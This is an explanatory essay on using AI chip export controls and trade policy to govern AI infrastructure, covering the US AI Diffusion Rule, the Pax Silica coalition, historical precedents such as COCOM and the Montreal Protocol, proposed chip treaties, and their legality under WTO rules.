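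AI chips are harder to follow. Customs data group them with ordinary computer parts and record their value and weight but not their TPP. The country on an invoice may also not be where the chips are delivered. In the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but products shipped there made up less than 2 per cent, because many companies handle their invoices in Singapore. Treating the billing figures as deliveries would make some $20 billion of ordinary sales look like rerouting.

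Analysts can compare the exports one country reports with the imports the next country reports. If Malaysia imported many more servers than its data centres could hold, the gap would be a reason for inspections. It would not show where the extra servers went, because smugglers can declare them as something else or carry them out unrecorded. Delays, resale and different ways of valuing goods produce similar gaps in legitimate trade.

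The controls also distort trade statistics. A licensed H200 goes from Taiwan to the United States for testing and then to Hong Kong, so one chip can be counted as two exports before it reaches a Chinese customer. If the customer instead uses a chip in Malaysia, Chinese customs records nothing, because only data crosses the border. When fewer H200s arrive in mainland China, trade data don't show how much of the drop is due to American export licences and how much to China's import approvals.

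## Can trade policy coordinate the governance of AI infrastructure?

Governments could use chip exports to spread common rules for AI. The countries that supply chips would sell them freely to governments that meet agreed standards and refuse the rest. The case for doing this has four premises:

1. A few states control the supply of advanced chips.
2. Access to the chips is worth a great deal to buyers.
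3. Suppliers can make access conditional on safety or security standards.
4. Suppliers can check whether buyers comply.

Security standards keep chips and models away from smugglers, thieves and foreign armies. Safety standards govern the models themselves, for example by requiring developers to test them for dangerous abilities. American export policy has dealt almost entirely with security, while most academic proposals are about safety.

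### How strong are the premises?

The first premise holds for now. A leading AI chip needs an American design, a Taiwanese factory, Dutch machines to print the circuits, and memory from South Korea or the United States. Any of these suppliers could interrupt the trade but none could run it alone, so the premise also requires them to agree. China is the main exception. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That was far below Nvidia's output but enough to fill several large data centres.

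There is good evidence that buyers value access to American technology. In 2023 and 2024, the Emirati AI company G42 began removing its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security commitments backed by the American and Emirati governments. But some governments put independence first. After Washington licensed H200 chips for sale to China, Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland, even though Chinese companies wanted them.

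The third premise is weaker. A condition works only if the buyer believes it will get chips by meeting it. The bilateral deals of 2025 and 2026 say only that the United States "may" take a partner's cooperation into account, and it dropped its only worldwide licensing scheme four months after publishing it.

Suppliers can check some kinds of compliance more easily than others. Power meters and cloud companies' billing records already show roughly how much computing a site does. In tests that Ansari reviews, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but the data centres were cooperating, and nobody has shown that the software works against an operator who disguises the work.

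Proving what a chip was used to train would require new hardware, such as a tamper-resistant counter on the chip. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years to deploy them widely. If work began in early 2027, inspectors could start relying on them between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, chipmaking may be less concentrated, which would undermine the first premise. Security conditions, such as who rents a chip and where it is, are much easier to check today than safety conditions.

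### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through COCOM, a committee that had no treaty and grew to 17 members. Delegates met in Paris and kept lists of arms, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, including computers. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed the consent of all the others, so the United States could veto a French or Japanese sale.

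Washington used both threats and rewards. A 1951 law let it cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. In the 1980s it offered easier licences to neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland if they adopted comparable controls. That offer is the closest historical precedent for the four-premise argument, because it gave outsiders better access to technology in return for meeting a standard.

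COCOM's members often disagreed. From 1952 they controlled exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the stricter controls in 1957 because it wanted more trade with China. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and the administration backed down within months.

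Companies also cheated. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Congress responded in 1988 by banning the company's products from the United States for three years. The import restrictions that BIS threatened in November 2026 are similar, but they would apply to whole countries.

The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, which closed in 1994. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on control lists by consensus, so Russia can block additions. They tell each other about some of the licences they refuse, but each government decides for itself what to export. Under its founding document, the arrangement does not target any state or group of states, so it was never designed to deny chips to China.

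Other members have worked around this. In September 2024 BIS imposed controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for Wassenaar agreement, and exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This is conditional access on a small scale, with the advantage that any government can read the condition and decide whether to meet it. But the condition covers only export controls and does not make AI safer in the countries that qualify.

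### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to manage the world's computing power through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the large clusters needed to train advanced models to be in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse. It also wanted foreign companies to have enough chips to find uses for AI that American ones would miss. It therefore sorted the world into three groups:

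| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany | Companies based there could buy with few limits |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the UAE | Licences, with a cap for each country |
| Third | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

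The cap for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H200s or 20,000 B200s. Small orders did not count towards it. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

Companies could also earn their own allowance, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For example, chips that a cloud company in India bought under ordinary licences would count against India's cap. If BIS then approved the company as a "national validated end user", its later purchases would count against its own allowance instead. To qualify, a company had to meet requirements on its ownership, staff, suppliers and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, a strict American standard for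 government cloud services. None of the requirements in the summary concerns how a trained model behaves.

A "universal" authorisation let companies headquartered in the first tier build in many countries under one approval. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. These requirements limited how much computing power smugglers or hostile states could reach, and kept most of the industry in the United States and its closest allies.

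Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the second tier. The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division also conflicted with the EU's single market. A company could normally move its servers from Berlin to Warsaw without going through customs, but the rule would have treated the move as a reexport from a first-tier country to a second-tier one.

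India, Singapore and the UAE objected to being kept at least a generation behind the best technology, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. They had a good case against the method, because a second-tier government could get a bigger cap by cooperating but the rule gave it no clear way into the first tier. Even Portugal and Poland, NATO members in the second tier, had no published score that they could work to improve.

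When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, it cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries in the rule's second tier. Because companies never had to comply, the withdrawal doesn't show whether conditional access works. It does show that a supplier that ranks countries loses goodwill immediately, while any gain in security comes later. All five countries that BIS placed under new licence requirements in November 2026 had been in the second tier.

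### Selling complete AI systems

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centre equipment, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. Commerce selects priority packages, and federal agencies can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Exports still need licences where the EAR require them.

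The programme tries to make other countries choose American technology over China's, whereas the Diffusion Rule aimed to limit how much of it they got. A country that builds its health service on an American package would find it expensive to switch, which would give Washington influence later. That dependence also gives the country a reason to hesitate, particularly after foreign users lost access to two Anthropic models overnight in June 2026.

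Partner countries want business for their own companies as well as access to the product. Some companies asked Commerce to let trusted foreign suppliers join the groups, but the Atlantic Council reports that non-American firms appear to be ineligible. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced a plan to integrate partner countries' companies into American packages. Commerce did not mention the plan in its guidance the following month.

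Unlike export controls, trade rules constrain how the programme is financed. The WTO's agreement on subsidies prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting, which can include government loans at below-market rates. Such loans are allowed if they follow the interest rate terms that the main lending countries have agreed through the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A rival supplier such as China could therefore challenge the financing, but it would face the same blocked appeals as in any other case against the United States.

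### Pax Silica

The State Department's main effort to coordinate the AI supply chain is a coalition called Pax Silica. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded it in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Qatar, the UAE, India, Sweden and the Philippines were among those that joined in the first half of 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature in June. Governments have since signed three separate documents:

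| Document | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains, from minerals to models |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI and more digital infrastructure |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology and five working groups |

Pax Silica's founding declaration, reproduced with Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), contains a loose version of the bargain. The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and they "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technologies. The text does not define a trusted partner, set a standard or commit any signatory to supplying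 chips. MDDI (2025), Singapore's digital ministry, described the declaration as non-binding.

The San Francisco Declaration is more specific about security. The seven founders signed it with India, Qatar and the UAE on 15 November 2026. It defines sensitive technologies as those whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks, and covers software and know-how as well as components. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. The working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security.

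Singapore's experience shows that membership guarantees little. Singapore was a founder and also signed the San Francisco text. Four days later, the BIS rule that requires a licence to send it advanced chips took effect. While the State Department was building a coalition of trusted partners that included Singapore, the Commerce Department listed Singapore as a diversion risk. A government deciding whether to join would reasonably ask what it would gain from being a trusted partner.

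The coalition also had two important gaps in its control of the supply chain, because the Netherlands and Taiwan were taking part but had not signed when the Atlantic Council assessed it. Both already restrict some exports to China, so Washington can maintain its controls without their signatures, but it would need their consent to turn Pax Silica into a body that decides who gets chips.

Funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or officials had spent. The most relevant project is a cargo-checking system of up to $50 million that would start in Panama. It would combine customs declarations, shipping records and cryptographic proof of what a shipment contains, and speed up cargo from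 trusted companies. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* suggests that such tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. If so, the system could strengthen the fourth premise more than another declaration would.

Bean concedes that critics call the coalition unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still thinks it is the best available group for its purpose. Chinese state media see it as a blockade. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it an "exclusive small circle" that will raise costs and slow innovation. That description could become accurate, but it is an exaggeration for now, because the declarations do not stop anyone from buying anything. The existing restrictions on buyers come from American export licensing, which predates the declarations.

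The Atlantic Council suggests that Pax Silica could become a common regulatory zone for AI. Its members already meet and have agreed on what counts as sensitive technology. But they would still have to write safety standards, which the founding declaration does not include, and Washington would have to let those standards influence its licensing decisions.

### Certification, chip clubs and treaties

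Researchers have proposed stricter arrangements. Robert Trager and colleagues set out one of the most developed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies or models. It would examine whether a country has adequate rules for advanced AI and enforces them. Certified countries would then apply two bans:

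- They would not export specialised AI chips and other key inputs to uncertified countries.
- They would not import goods that contain AI, or whose production relied on it, from uncertified countries.

The idea of certifying governments comes partly from aviation. The UN's aviation agency audits national regulators, and the United States can stop airlines from a country with weak oversight from adding flights there. Certifying governments keeps inspectors out of most companies and lets each country choose its own laws. The risk is that a country passes good laws but does not enforce them. The import ban is also hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an AI model helped design a washing machine.

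Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition that would start with the United States and the allies that control the chip supply. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to spread civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. Members would commit to regulating their own advanced AI, sharing its benefits with other countries, and keeping chips from states that would undercut the rules. Sharing benefits gives outsiders a reason to accept rules they did not write. The plan depends heavily on the first commitment, because members that didn't regulate their own developers could hardly demand safety laws from buyers.

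Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which Ansari summarises, is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they have a right to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield regards the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 as the beginnings of a non-proliferation system for chips. They lack the treaty's promise of access for countries that comply.

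The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Members would control exports of chips and chipmaking inputs, and other countries could gain access to AI infrastructure by joining.

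The draft treaty's limits are far below those in American export law. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 250,000, roughly a fiftieth of the 12 million at which BIS now controls rented computing power. A company renting just under the BIS threshold, and using its chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. The American rule was not written to prevent dangerous training runs everywhere, and a government with that aim could not simply extend the rule to more countries.

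*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine export controls with limits on chip production, a worldwide chip registry and hardware that stops working after a set number of operations. It cites the Wassenaar Arrangement as one model, but Wassenaar has neither inspectors nor penalties. A government that caps how many chips its factories make for all buyers, domestic and foreign, is probably not restricting exports, so Article XI of the GATT would be less of an obstacle to a cap than to an export licence. But a cap would also hurt American buyers, so a government is more likely to choose the licence.

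The proposals differ most over China. O'Keefe's coalition could begin without China, but the treaty Scher and colleagues propose needs it as a founder. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Export controls aimed at China and a treaty led by China are not easy to pursue at once. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in return for a treaty, but Washington kept chip controls out of its truce with Beijing over minerals.

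### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that trade bans can help spread a common standard. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990 its members banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they banned exports to those countries. They also restricted products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out would therefore lose its CFC suppliers and customers in member countries.

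By 2009 every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade bans probably helped persuade South Korea, which had been expanding its own CFC production. Joining was also attractive because developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer members paid their additional costs. A country could avoid the trade bans without joining if the members found that it met the standard.

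A chip agreement could copy the fund, the delay and the exemption for outsiders that comply. But it would differ from the protocol in several ways:

- **Who gives something up.** Rich countries phased out their own CFCs first. Under most chip proposals, the suppliers keep the most powerful computers and decide who else may have them.
- **Substitutes.** Chemical companies were developing replacements for CFCs. A country refused AI chips has no comparable alternative, except to buy from China or build its own.
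- **Detection.** A laboratory can find CFCs in a product. The protocol's members considered banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.
- **The benefit of staying out.** A country that kept using CFCs gained cheap refrigerants. One that ignored AI limits might gain a military advantage.

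The first difference matters most politically because the Montreal Protocol's trade bans looked like enforcement of a rule that everyone would eventually follow, while the Diffusion Rule's caps looked to many governments like a way to protect the American lead. A chip agreement would be more credible if the suppliers applied its safety limits to their own data centres.

### Could a chip club be lawful?

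Suppose a group of WTO members allowed chip exports only to countries that met the group's safety standards. The members' licences would restrict exports and so breach Article XI of the GATT unless an exception applied. They would probably also breach the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I. In 1952 Norway and Denmark complained that Belgium charged a levy on goods from countries whose family allowance systems differed from its own, and a panel found that this broke Article I. Making chip exports depend on the importing country's AI laws looks much the same.

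The club could then turn to one of the general exceptions in Article XX, which covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". It would have to show a real risk, but it would not need scientific agreement. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority view from respected experts. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

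Proving that the ban was necessary would be harder, because a complainant could propose a less restrictive measure, such as selling the chips to a monitored data centre. The opening words of Article XX also forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. Two disputes show how a chip club could pass or fail that test.

In *US – Shrimp*, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. The United States lost in 1998 because it demanded essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries. It then accepted programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own and made a real effort to negotiate. Malaysia challenged the revised policy, but the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001. A chip club would therefore have to accept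 different national laws that achieve the same level of safety and give every country a fair chance to qualify.

*Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007) shows the legal risk of exempting allies from a trade restriction. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, partly because piles of waste tyres breed mosquitoes that carry disease, but exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban could protect health but rejected the exemption, because tyres from Uruguay posed the same health risk as tyres from Europe. By the same reasoning, a club could not waive its safety standard for a military ally. It would also struggle to justify refusing chips to countries for lacking safety rules that its own members had not adopted. The Diffusion Rule's tiers would have failed this test if BIS had defended them as a safety measure.

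The security exception in Article XXI suits a club with security standards better than one with safety standards. A member could use it to refuse chips to buyers that supply an army, but lacking an AI safety law does not make a country a military supplier. A general fear of advanced AI would also be an unusual basis for claiming an "emergency in international relations", unless governments had come close to conflict over it.

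A UN Security Council resolution would provide a firmer basis, because Article XXI(c) covers action that members take to meet their UN obligations to maintain peace and security. Resolution 1540, which in 2004 required all countries to control exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, is a partial precedent. China and Russia would have to support a similar resolution on AI chips, or at least abstain. That is unrealistic for a club against China, but possible for the treaty that Scher and colleagues want China to lead.

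### Would a chip club last?

One objection is that security and commercial aims conflict. The American government calls chips a threat in Chinese hands, yet it has allowed some to be sold to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, and it promotes exports to almost everyone else. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, told the Hudson Institute that "our security is inseparable from our technological edge". If so, officials can describe almost any advantage for American companies as a security matter, and partners will find it hard to tell which promises the United States would keep if it received a good commercial offer.

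Commercial interest can also hold a coalition together. Bean argues that Pax Silica will fail unless its partners see clear benefits, and the Montreal Protocol worked partly because chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. The way to handle mixed motives is to write down the conditions for a sale, so that any buyer who meets them gets the chips regardless of how the sale affects American competitors. BIS's 2024 exemption for countries with equivalent controls is an example. Its H200 rule does the opposite, because the supply conditions put American customers first.

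Excluded states may build their own supply. China is already doing so, even though this means turning away most H200s. If Chinese factories produce enough to export, uncertified countries will be able to buy from them instead. The Soviet Union also built its own computers, copying IBM's designs from around 1970, but remained years behind, which gives some support to the argument that exclusion still gains time. That time is useful only if governments use it to agree on rules, and each year of exclusion gives China less reason to join them. A club that China could enter on published terms would weaken its motive to build a rival supply chain, though probably not remove it.

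A third difficulty is that the WTO decides by consensus, so China or India could block an agreement that made chip restrictions part of WTO law. The Electronic Commerce Agreement has already run into this problem. But governments can form a club outside the WTO, as they did with COCOM, and the WTO's rules also allow waivers. In 2003 members granted one to governments in the Kimberley Process, which certifies that rough diamonds have not financed rebel wars. The waiver let them refuse to trade diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Members normally grant waivers by consensus, but the WTO's founding treaty allows three-quarters of them, or 125 of 166, to approve one.

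Such a majority is conceivable for an open scheme with funding for poorer countries, but very unlikely for one in which Washington chooses the members. The United States may not want a waiver, since asking for one would imply that its existing controls need permission.

Faster chips and more efficient training are the most serious long-term threat to controls on compute. A B200 has about two and a half times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, and developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If these training improvements cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would need 10²⁴ in three years, and the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would no longer prevent it. Two capable models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, already used only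 four to five times that limit.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly lower the threshold, based on tests of what models can do with less computing power. Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research into better training methods. Lowering the threshold can keep pace with those methods for a while, but each reduction subjects more universities and ordinary businesses to controls. Enforcing a restriction on research would require inspecting research as well as chips, which trade policy cannot do. Controls on compute should stay effective longer for the most advanced models and for running AI on a large scale, because efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips.

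### Coordination without trade bans

Some governance of AI infrastructure does not require export controls. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The duties apply to any company that sells such a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. This works like Trager's import ban on a smaller scale, and it is easier to defend under trade rules because European developers face the same duties. The Act does not cover models that nobody offers in the EU, such as one built for a foreign army. Ansari also points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures for computing power.

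Governments can also test models together. Britain's AI Security Institute examines new models by agreement with their developers. Voluntary testing produces the evidence that a safety standard would need, and it can start without a treaty or a tariff, though developers can refuse. Trade measures cannot settle the technical question of what a safe model is, but they could supply a penalty once testers agree on the answer.

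The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, is a model for a middle course. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, yet banks treat listed countries with caution, and governments change their laws to get off the lists. A similar body could assess how well countries prevent chip smuggling and oversee large data centres. Countries that supply chips could use its reports when they decide on licences. Malaysia or Singapore would at least know which shortcomings to fix, and the assessors would not be the officials who promote American chips.

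Direct bargaining between the United States and China has produced the clearest result so far on how governments use AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and did not provide for inspections, but neither side had to give up chips or change export rules to make it. Limits on large training runs would require much more trust, because each government would want to inspect the other's data centres. Chip access could be part of that bargain only if the United States were willing to sell China more chips in return for inspections, and if China still wanted to buy them.
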